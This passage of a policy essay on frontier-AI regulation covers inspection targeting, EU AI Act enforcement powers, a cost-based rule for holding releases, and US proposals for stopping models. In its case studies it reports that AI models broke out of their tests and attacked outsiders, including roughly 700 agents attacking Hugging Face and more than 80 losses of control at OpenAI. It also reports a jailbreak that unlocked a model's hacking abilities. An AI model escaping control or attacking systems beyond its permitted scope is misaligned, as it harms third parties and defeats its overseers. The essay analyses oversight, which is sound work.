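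The economists then built a model of how the regulator chooses plants to inspect, using the experiment to estimate its main quantities. Officials focused heavily on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. In the model, the inspections that officials assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have, even though officials had poor information about pollution. Better monitoring would have cut emissions further. The factor of three depends on the model's assumptions about how plants respond. The experiment itself supports the weaker claim that extra random visits achieved little.

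Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, asked whether a better rule for choosing which workplaces to inspect could improve on an agency's existing choices. Under one programme, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, listed establishments with high injury rates and picked some of them at random for inspection, so the inspected workplaces could be compared fairly with similar ones that OSHA left alone. An inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

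The researchers next used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. By inspecting those workplaces, OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries as it did. It would have done nearly as well by inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, without estimating the effect of an inspection. Either rule would have produced more than $1 billion in social value over the decade studied. OSHA did not try either rule, so these are estimates, but the random choice of workplaces gives them a firmer basis than most such estimates.

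In Gujarat, experienced officials did better than chance, and in the United States a statistical prediction would have done better than a simple list. Both results favour using good information to choose targets. They also show the value of keeping some choices random, because without random inspections neither team could have measured how much targeting helped.

### What changes with a handful of companies

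Much of this doesn't apply to frontier AI. OSHA's prediction rule needed thousands of workplaces with recorded injuries. An AI-safety regulator has perhaps ten developers and no recorded catastrophes, so it has nothing to train such a rule on. It also can't leave half the developers alone for five years as a comparison group.

No frontier developer should go a year without a visit, the way half of Gujarat's plants could. With ten companies, the regulator can give every new frontier model a basic examination and be selective only about which models to examine further.

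The AI Office doesn't have time to investigate every question. Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that more than 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff worked on safety shortly before its enforcement powers began. That is about four people for each of ten developers. If each developer had three important models and the Office had ten questions about each model, it would face 300 investigations, some of which would take a specialist team weeks.

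OSHA's experience suggests ranking these by what an examination would change. The value of asking a question is roughly q × Δ, where q is the chance that the answer changes the regulator's decision and Δ is the harm that the changed decision prevents. For a new model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, the regulator might ask whether it can break into a well-defended network unaided, or whether it can write convincing fraudulent emails. Nobody knows the answer to the first question, and it would determine how strong the safeguards must be. If everybody already knows that the model can write the emails, q is close to zero for the second question and testing it would waste time, even though fraudulent emails are far more common and might get the higher risk score.

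Δ still contains a guess about the probability of a catastrophe, but the guess cancels out when the regulator compares two tests for the same danger. The regulator can also check its estimates of q by recording before each test whether its staff expect the result to change a decision, then counting how often it did. This won't work for dangers that nobody has thought of, so a regulator should set aside part of its testing time for questions that it picks at random or that outsiders propose, even if they look unpromising.

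### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office made its first such choice in August 2026, when it used its new power to send information requests (formal demands for documents or answers). Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose and the information required. Each question must also relate to a duty in the AI Act.

The requests went out on 24 August, according to both Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, and Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had been sent them, so the date of 29 August given in an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary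 site, can't be right. That date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, published that weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Sources disagree about how many companies received each set of questions. The best available figures are from October, when Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that about 10 companies received safety questions and about 20 others received copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. These figures roughly match the Commission's total of "more than thirty" companies for both subjects, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026)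 reports. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, instead says that more than 30 companies received copyright questions, with the safety questions in addition to those.

| | Safety questions | Copyright questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | About 10 companies | About 20 companies |
| Basis for selection | The most advanced models, though not every provider of them | No published summary of training data, or no reply to informal questions |
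| Subjects | Protection against theft of the model, access for outside testers, response to their advice, monitoring after release | Compliance with copyright rules, data used for training |

On copyright, the Office wrote to companies that had not published the summary of training data required by the AI Act, or that had ignored its informal questions. Anyone can check whether a summary exists, and a company can avoid the next round by publishing one. But if the Office looks only for missing documents, a large developer may be able to satisfy it with a vague summary. In January 2026, Hugging Face and other open-source providers had published detailed summaries while the large commercial developers lagged behind, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. In March, an AI Office official complained that larger providers had been hesitant while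 some smaller ones had been forthcoming, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*.

For safety, the Office selected providers first by capability and then, apparently, by how much it already knew about them. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them. Yet cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that both companies received requests, even though the Commission said it was in close contact with them about their July incidents. The Office may have sent those requests because of the incidents, or because it wanted answers in a form it could hold the companies to.

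Sparing a provider because it talks openly makes sense if the Office already has the answers, but less so as a reward for cooperation, since a cooperative developer may have weak protection against theft and not know it. The Office could instead send the same few safety questions to every provider of the most advanced models and let cooperative ones refer to documents they had already submitted. This would mean little extra work for those companies, and the Office could compare all the answers.

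The questions about theft of a model, access for outside testers and monitoring after release were sensible because these subjects matter for every developer, whatever its latest model can do, so the answers won't be out of date after the next release. The Office also sent guidance on how to do an outside evaluation, according to TVN24, which should make later test results easier to compare. But the subjects Virkkunen listed only partly match the events of that summer. The July break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during the companies' own tests, so monitoring after release would not have caught them, and protection against theft does not protect outsiders a model might attack. A question about how developers isolate models during testing would have had a high q, because the break-ins had just shown that two leading companies' methods could fail.

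## How quickly and firmly should it act?

An information request is one of the mildest measures a regulator can take. If the answers point to a dangerous flaw, the regulator must choose a stronger measure, often within days and before anyone knows how serious the flaw is.

### The enforcement ladder

An enforcement ladder is a graded series of interventions, from advice and questions up to fines and withdrawal from the market. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the idea in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. A regulator starts near the bottom, with persuasion. If the company doesn't respond, it moves up to warnings, then penalties, and finally revoking the company's right to operate. Once the company complies, the regulator moves back down.

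Ayres and Braithwaite argued that companies break rules for different reasons. One company may have misunderstood a rule and will correct its mistake when somebody points it out. If the regulator punishes it straight away, it will become defensive and share less information. Another may have calculated that breaking the rule is profitable, and friendly advice only gives it more time to do so. The regulator often can't tell at first which kind of company it is facing, but it can deal with both by starting gently and escalating if necessary. The harshest sanction has to be severe, because a company that could lose its business has a good reason to settle at the first conversation. The regulator also needs intermediate sanctions. The Dutch Finance Ministry concluded about its own powers that an authority with only extreme options will hardly ever use them.

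The method assumes that the regulator and the company will meet many times, and that an early violation does limited damage. Neither assumption is safe for frontier AI. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights on Friday, and testers find on Wednesday that the model gives real help with a biological weapon. The regulator has no time to begin with a friendly letter and escalate gradually. The law should therefore let it start with stronger measures when the harm would be irreversible.

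### The AI Act's powers

The EU AI Act contains a ladder of this kind for general-purpose models. It starts with informal dialogue, and four articles set out the formal powers.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91: information request | Demand the documentation that the Act requires, and other information it needs to assess compliance | It must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline |
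| 92: evaluation | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include the source code | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93: corrective measures | Request that the provider meet its basic duties or reduce a systemic risk | For reducing a risk, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| 93: restriction, withdrawal or recall | Request that the provider limit or end the model's availability in the EU | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
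| 101: fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider, intentionally or through negligence, broke the Act or refused a request, access or a measure |

Every other enforcement measure depends on the fine. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that a provider risks a fine merely by refusing an information request. Even for the strongest measure, withdrawal of a model, Article 93 speaks only of "requesting" it, so the threat of a fine is what makes the provider obey. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion, which is a large penalty for hiding a document. But a company that earns €5 billion a year from the model in Europe might prefer to pay the fine and keep selling, and Article 101 has no daily penalty that would grow until the company complied.

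Parts of the text allow the AI Office to move fast. It can evaluate a model for systemic risk without sending an information request first, and Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before a withdrawal. If a provider offers during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case, which is quicker than a contested order. Other parts slow the Office down. It must consult a board of the member states before an evaluation, and the Commission must hear the provider before fining it. These articles also contain no emergency procedure.

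Companies will watch how the Commission uses these powers. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that in July 2026, shortly before the Commission gained them, researchers and civil-society organisations urged its leaders to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models, and to look at biological and loss-of-control risks without waiting for a major incident.

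Ayres and Braithwaite's theory supports the call, since a company that has never seen the regulator use its strongest powers may doubt that it will. But a failed early case would teach developers that they could safely resist, for example if the Commission ordered a withdrawal and the European courts struck down the order. The Office's compliance team had only 34 people in July, Soares reports, and the Commission was asking for 38 more staff for the Office in the 2027 budget. The Commission could also expect political retaliation. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The best early cases are therefore those where the breach is easy to prove, such as when a provider ignores an information request or answers it misleadingly.

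### A rule for stopping a release

Holding back a model is a much harder decision, because the regulator usually has to make it while the evidence is incomplete. A simple rule compares the expected costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the model has a serious flaw, L the loss that a hold would avert if it does, and D the cost of the delay. The regulator should hold the release when

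p × L > D, which is the same as p > D / L.

Suppose a month's hold costs the developer and its customers $200 million, and would avert a $10 billion loss if there is a serious flaw. The threshold for acting is then $200 million / $10 billion, or a 2% chance of a serious flaw. The regulator should act whether the chance is 5% or 50%, so it doesn't need to know which, and it would act far too late if it waited until a flaw was more likely than not.

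L is usually smaller than the total damage the flaw could do. For example, a flaw might let attackers cause $40 billion of damage. If engineers have an even chance of fixing it during the hold, and attackers could do half the damage anyway with a rival's model, the hold averts an expected $10 billion (0.5 × 0.5 × $40 billion).

L also depends on whether a release can be reversed. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off at the first signs of misuse. If this would prevent 90% of the loss, a hold before release averts only the remaining $1 billion, and the threshold rises to 20%. Nobody can switch off published weights, so their threshold stays at 2%. The regulator should therefore stop an open release on weaker evidence than it would need to stop a hosted one.

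The regulator can also reverse its own decision, so it has a reason to start with a short hold. A three-day hold would cost about $20 million at the same daily rate. If three days of testing would prevent $5 billion in losses, half the total, the hold is worth its cost whenever p exceeds 0.4%.

If a cheaper measure is available, a hold is justified only at a higher probability of harm. Suppose a tighter filter would cost $10 million and avert $5 billion in harm. The filter is better than doing nothing if p is above 0.2%. The month-long hold would avert an extra $5 billion but cost an extra $190 million, so it is better than the filter only if p is above 3.8%. Between these two figures, the regulator should respond proportionately, which here means requiring the filter and letting the release go ahead.

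A regulator that follows the rule will raise many false alarms. At exactly 2%, 49 out of 50 holds will prove unnecessary, but the policy still breaks even because fifty holds cost $10 billion and avert one loss of $10 billion. False alarms also do harm that D leaves out, since developers may stop volunteering information and ministers may ignore the next warning. If each false alarm costs an extra amount F, the condition becomes p × L > D + (1 − p) × F. With F at $100 million, the threshold rises from 2% to about 3%.

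False alarms are also evidence about the regulator's judgement. Suppose its staff put p at 10% each time, stop forty releases and never find a serious flaw. If their estimates were right, the chance of this happening was 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, so they should lower them. If they had put p at 2% each time, the chance would have been about 45%, and the same result would give them little reason to change their estimates.

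The rule's weakness is that p and L are guesses. An official who wants to stop a release can justify it by assuming a larger disaster. If L is $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and few developers could show that their model was safer than that. The regulator should therefore include these figures in its written reasons for each hold, so that a reviewer can challenge them. The two sides can then at least see whether they disagree about the flaw, the damage or the cost of waiting.

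### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two of the world's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released earlier that month, was a similar model for the general public, with safeguards that passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model.

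Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the department sent Anthropic a private letter on 12 June. The company now needed permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Gold in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers worldwide, including Americans, probably because it is hard to check the nationality of everyone who uses an online service.

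The government acted because a "trusted partner", which CNN identified as Amazon, said it had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak reportedly gave users of Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, calling the jailbreaks "simple" and pointing out that other public models had similar weaknesses.

In terms of the stopping rule, Anthropic was arguing that L was small, because attackers who lost access to Fable could turn to another model. That argument is only partly convincing, because similar jailbreaks of other models would matter only if those models were about as capable. A jailbreak gives an attacker only what the underlying model can do, and experts told CNN that Mythos could exploit weaknesses at an unprecedented pace.

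Anthropic's executives then negotiated with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and other officials. On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos to organisations the government had approved. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Lutnick wrote that the company had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models.

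The department did well on speed. It acted within two weeks of Fable's release and lifted the controls in stages once Anthropic had met its concerns. The department was lucky that Anthropic hosted the models itself, because the same letter would have achieved nothing if the weights had already been public.

The government explained itself poorly in public. The letter was private, and the press had to find out who had reported the flaw. Nobody published the test that Fable had failed or the one it later passed, so other developers could not learn what they had to fix. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues demanded answers about the administration's standards for judging how dangerous a model is. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) calls those standards opaque and the handling of Anthropic's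 and OpenAI's models haphazard.

Export controls, the order's legal basis, didn't fit the danger. They are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, but an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as easily. The order protected the public from that criminal only because Anthropic shut the models down for everybody. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the order also raised doubts about whether export controls can regulate access to models at all.

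The route of appeal was weakest. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from the usual statute on court review of federal agencies. A company can generally appeal within the department but has few grounds for going to court. Anthropic negotiated while its best products were offline, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the jailbreak had justified the shutdown.

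The order also affected OpenAI, which had not received it. At the government's request, the company first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

### Who may stop a release, and who reviews it?

American politicians, companies and campaigners have proposed several replacements for such improvised orders. They disagree about who should be able to stop a model and what should happen while a court considers the case.

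OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give no one the power to block a release. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan (2026), in a commentary for the Institute for Security + Technology also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that the evaluation would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up. Even with enough staff, CAISI could not stop a developer from publishing its warning and releasing the model anyway.

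The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the secretary of commerce restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation, so the total fine would grow the longer a developer defied it, unlike under the European rules.

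*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes letting a senior official issue emergency orders that take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. If it does, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

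Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could block certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In September the negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how far this power should extend.

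Anthropic has drafted its own bill. It would allow only a federal judge to suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Who may stop a release | Who reviews the decision | Meanwhile |
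|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | Nobody, as there is no order to review | The developer can release once CAISI finishes or misses its deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | A departmental hearing, then federal courts, if the developer asks | The order applies for up to 45 days, or 90 if final |
| ARI's blueprint | Senior officials named in the law | A court, at the government's request | The order applies, but lapses after 72 hours if the government doesn't go to court |
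| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | The federal government | A federal court, if the company sues | Still unpublished |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | The judge decides before any stop | The model stays available |

These differences would have mattered in the June case. Under Anthropic's draft, Fable would have stayed online until a judge had ruled on the jailbreak. Under ARI's blueprint, the order of 12 June would have lapsed on 15 June unless the government had taken its evidence to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could have lasted until 27 July, but the department would have had to tell Anthropic in writing what would end the order. The Act would also be federal officials' only means of restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use export controls for that purpose, though they might still claim to be acting for another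 reason.

ARI has the best procedure. The order comes first, which matters when the harm is irreversible, and it ends quickly if the government can't defend it. At the earlier rate of $200 million a month, a wrongful order costs about $20 million if it lasts 72 hours and about $300 million if it lasts 45 days.

The FRONTIER Act has the better standard of evidence. The House bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), so a risk can qualify even if the harm is unlikely. A 3% chance of a $10 billion loss justifies a hold under the stopping rule, but a judge might well refuse to call it "imminent severe harm". A law could combine the FRONTIER Act's standard with ARI's deadline.

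None of these proposals is law in December 2026. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that in September he hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could be part of a package ready for a vote in December. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that a committee could take up the bill only after the November election, in the last weeks of this Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

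### The cost to innovation

Opponents say a power to block models would slow American companies and help their foreign competitors. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could damage the country's competitiveness, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. When the heads of several leading developers called for a slower pace in September, Trump replied that strong regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

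There are good reasons for this. A national regulator can stop only the companies within its reach, while foreign rivals keep releasing models. A hold also takes the model away from people who use it for protection. Anthropic had first given Mythos to selected partners to secure critical software, and the June order interrupted that kind of work. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but may never notice the benefits they delayed.

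The stopping rule already takes account of much of this. The losses of customers and defenders belong in D, and if a foreign rival is about to offer the same ability, the hold averts less and L falls. The effect also depends on whether the regulator stops a release or development. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival. An 18-day hold on a release uses up about a tenth of that lead. If the developer keeps training its next model in the meantime, the delays don't add up, and each model arrives 18 days late. But an order to stop development shrinks the lead every day it lasts. The FRONTIER Act allows both kinds of order, and the secretary should need much stronger evidence to stop development than to hold a release.

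Uncertainty may harm innovation more than the power to block releases does. Developers could not have planned for the June letter as they could for a published test with a deadline. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 shows that companies may have to hold models back even when no law clearly gives the government the power to demand it. If legislators refuse to create such a power, officials may still block releases, but without rules.

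### Suing after the event

A government can also let developers release what they like and sue them if something goes wrong. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance (conduct that harms a whole community) and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta says that OpenAI made misleading statements about its safety. Both claims rest on general law, so the state could bring them without a regulator with special powers over AI.

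According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint describes an attack by about 700 AI agents that lasted around two and a half days. It also says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims yet.

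A lawsuit avoids the main difficulty of the stopping rule because nobody has to guess p for an attack that has already happened. Both sides can present evidence in public, and an independent judge decides. The threat of a suit also gives every developer a reason to be careful without delaying any release.

But the state sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and a judgment may take years, whereas the June order took effect at once. The fixed penalties California seeks are also small, at $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two named OpenAI entities would together pay 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state's other demands matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes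 in how the company works. Such an order could prevent another incident, but it would come after the first had done its damage and from a judge with no testing staff.

Lawsuits are least effective against the largest harms. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a $5 trillion judgment may affect it much the same as the threat of a $50 billion one. Hugging Face survived the July attack, and its chief executive described it on television two weeks later. For a flaw that could kill thousands of people, though, the regulator needs the power to act before release.

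## Do selectivity and decisiveness conflict?

A regulator can stop a dangerous release only if it has examined the right model and still has staff free to act on what it found. The same few specialists are needed to choose targets and to act against them. The Dutch framework lists both selectivity and decisiveness without ranking them.

### Why they seem to conflict

Careful selection takes time. Before officials can tell which of 300 possible investigations would change a decision, they have to read the developers' documents and ask questions. If that takes a month, they may test a model the developer is about to replace.

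A narrow search also produces limited evidence. Suppose the regulator tests one model's hacking ability and finds it alarming. The developer replies that other public models have similar weaknesses, as Anthropic did over Fable 5. A regulator that has tested no other model can't answer this, and has to test others before it can act.

One large case can also occupy staff who would otherwise work on other cases. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on enforcement, quotes William Reilly, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as saying that four out of five of his decisions ended up in court. A frontier developer can afford years of litigation. Heyes also describes a model in which a company can reduce its fines by complying or by hiring better lawyers, so a stricter standard may lead it to spend more on lawyers and less on compliance.

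Finally, a company that the regulator singles out will ask why its rivals escaped. The economist Winston Harrington, whom Heyes quotes, warned that severe but rarely used penalties "might seem capricious and unfair". According to *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005), a US Supreme Court ruling obliged the EPA to choose plants for inspection by neutral criteria, such as location and the time since the last visit. A regulator may therefore have to defend its choice of target before a court will consider the violation.

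These objections assume that the regulator's behavior doesn't affect which violations occur. But a developer decides how careful to be partly by guessing what the regulator will do, so selectivity and decisiveness depend on each other.

### What makes a developer comply

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed law enforcement as an economic problem. The public decides how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of catching and convicting an offender, and how severe the punishment should be. Applied to a regulator, the theory predicts that a company which cares only about money will comply when

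chance of inspection × chance that a sanction follows × fine > gain from cutting corners.

The left side is the expected fine. Selectivity raises the chance of inspection for the chosen companies, and decisiveness raises the chance that a sanction follows. Because the condition multiplies these two chances, if either is very low, raising the other adds little to the expected fine.

Suppose a regulator oversees eight developers and has enough specialist teams for two deep inspections a quarter. A developer gains 1 unit (say, €100 million) each quarter that it cuts corners, for example by skipping expensive safety tests, and pays a fine of 3 units if caught. Assume for now that an inspection always finds the violation and that a fine always follows.

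If the regulator picks two of the eight at random, each developer faces a 0.25 chance of inspection. The expected fine is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the gain, so all eight cut corners. If the regulator instead announces that it will draw both inspections from a list of four, the expected fine for those four is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so they comply. The other four still cut corners. Compliance rises from none to half without any extra staff.

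*The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2002) makes the same argument about taxes. Suppose a false deduction saves a taxpayer $100 and the penalty is $1,000. If the authority audits 6% of taxpayers, the expected penalty is $60, so everybody cheats. If it instead audits 12% of the people whose names begin with A to M and nobody else, the expected penalty for that half is $120, so they stop cheating. A person's initial doesn't predict their honesty, so the benefit comes from concentrating the audits.

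The four developers must know that they are on the list. If the regulator kept the list secret, each of the eight would put its chance of inspection at 0.25 and none would comply. It must also be hard for the four to get off the list, for example by moving risky work to an affiliated company that the regulator isn't watching.

Now suppose that only half of the violations that inspectors find lead to a fine, because officials hesitate or courts overturn their decisions. The expected fine for the four falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75, and they go back to cutting corners, even though the regulator chose its targets just as well as before.

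The condition also determines how long the list can be. The number of developers on it must be smaller than

inspections × chance that a sanction follows × fine / gain.

If a fine always follows, this is 2 × 1 × 3 / 1 = 6, so the list can hold five developers. If a fine follows half the time, it is 3, and the list can hold only two. Decisiveness therefore lets the same inspectors keep more developers compliant.

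Acting on poor evidence doesn't have this effect, because a developer that might be fined even if it complies has less reason to comply. The deterrent depends on the difference between the chance of a sanction if it cheats and if it doesn't. Suppose a hasty regulator punishes 90% of the violators it inspects, but also 30% of the developers it inspects that followed the rules. For the list of four, the deterrent is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) × 3 = 0.9, so the developers cut corners. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical paper on audits, likewise finds that false positives reduce the benefit of auditing.

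### What an open case costs

The example so far assumes that punishing a violation takes no staff time. Suppose one open case occupies one of the two inspection teams. The other team can inspect only one of the four developers on the list, so each faces an expected fine of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Until the case ends, that is too low to deter any of them from cutting corners. The regulator could shorten the list to two, but either way, acting decisively against one developer reduces its supervision of the others.

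| Situation | Chance of inspection | Chance of a sanction | Expected fine | Developers that comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inspections, random among eight | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | None |
| Two inspections, announced list of four | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| The same list, but sanctions follow half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | None |
| The same list, but an open case uses up one inspection | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | None |
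| Three inspections, random among eight | 0.375 | 1 | 1.125 | 8 |

Selectivity and decisiveness thus create incentives that reinforce each other, but they draw on the same staff. This conflict gets worse as more developers break the rules. If every developer on the list complies, there are no cases to pursue, so both teams can inspect and the threat that deters violations stays credible. If two developers break the rules at once, their cases may occupy both teams, leaving no staff to deal with the others. *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2020) shows that, for this reason, the same limited staff can sustain either high or low compliance.

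A regulator may therefore gain a lot from extra staff early on. The crime-policy scholar Mark Kleiman explains in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) that a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect if it tips a group from a high rate of violations to a low one. The AI Office is in its first months of enforcement, when developers are still forming expectations, so temporary staff might be worth more to it now than a larger permanent team in three years.

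A successful case can also make up for some of the resources it takes by changing what other companies expect. Shimshack and Ward studied 217 American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996, when regulators imposed only 24 fines for the pollutants in question, averaging $48,000. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year, and other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. An additional inspection had a much smaller effect, and formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

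In the example, suppose the eight developers believe a sanction follows half the time, so only a list of two works. If the regulator wins a case and convinces them that sanctions always follow, the list can grow to five once the case is over. The effect may be weaker in AI, where each developer can argue that its model and mistake were unlike anyone else's.

Delay can weaken deterrence. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a company that doesn't know whether its inspector is able to carry out an audit. Each missed audit adds to the company's doubt, so even an inspector who is willing to act may deter very little. An audit that finds nothing can still help, because it shows that the inspector was able to do it. A regulator that stops all inspections during a big case therefore misses the violations it would have found and also gives companies reason to doubt that it can audit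 them.

### Closer attention to past violators

The list in the example is arbitrary, and the regulator could choose it by past behaviour instead. Harrington proposed a model of this kind in 1988 to explain why American factories mostly obeyed pollution rules, although regulators seldom punished those that didn't. Heyes, citing Harrington, reports that Connecticut had about 800 known violations in an average year, but only 21 led to penalties, which averaged $221.

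In Harrington's model, the regulator divides companies into a lightly watched group and a closely watched one. A company caught breaking the rules in the light group moves to the close group, where inspections are more frequent and fines are higher. If it passes an inspection there, it may return to the light group. A company in the close group therefore complies both to avoid the fine and to have a chance of lighter oversight.

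The second reason can be strong. Suppose the gain from cutting corners in the example rises to 3.5, more than the fine. A developer would then cut corners even if it were sure of being inspected and fined every quarter. Each quarter, the regulator now inspects one of two closely watched developers and one of the other six. A violator caught among the six is not fined but moves to the closely watched group, while a developer in that group that passes an inspection moves out. On average, one developer enters the group each quarter and one leaves.

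A closely watched developer that keeps cutting corners expects to pay 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 in fines each quarter indefinitely. If it values each quarter at 90% of the one before, these fines add up to 15. If it instead complies only when it is in the close group, its total cost is 12.5, including the gains it gives up. It therefore complies while the regulator watches it closely.

The other six developers, however, break the rules the whole time. In the model, companies in the close group behave well because they want to move to the light group, where they can get away with violations. That may be acceptable when regulating minor pollution, but an AI-safety regulator can't let six of eight developers skip their safety tests.

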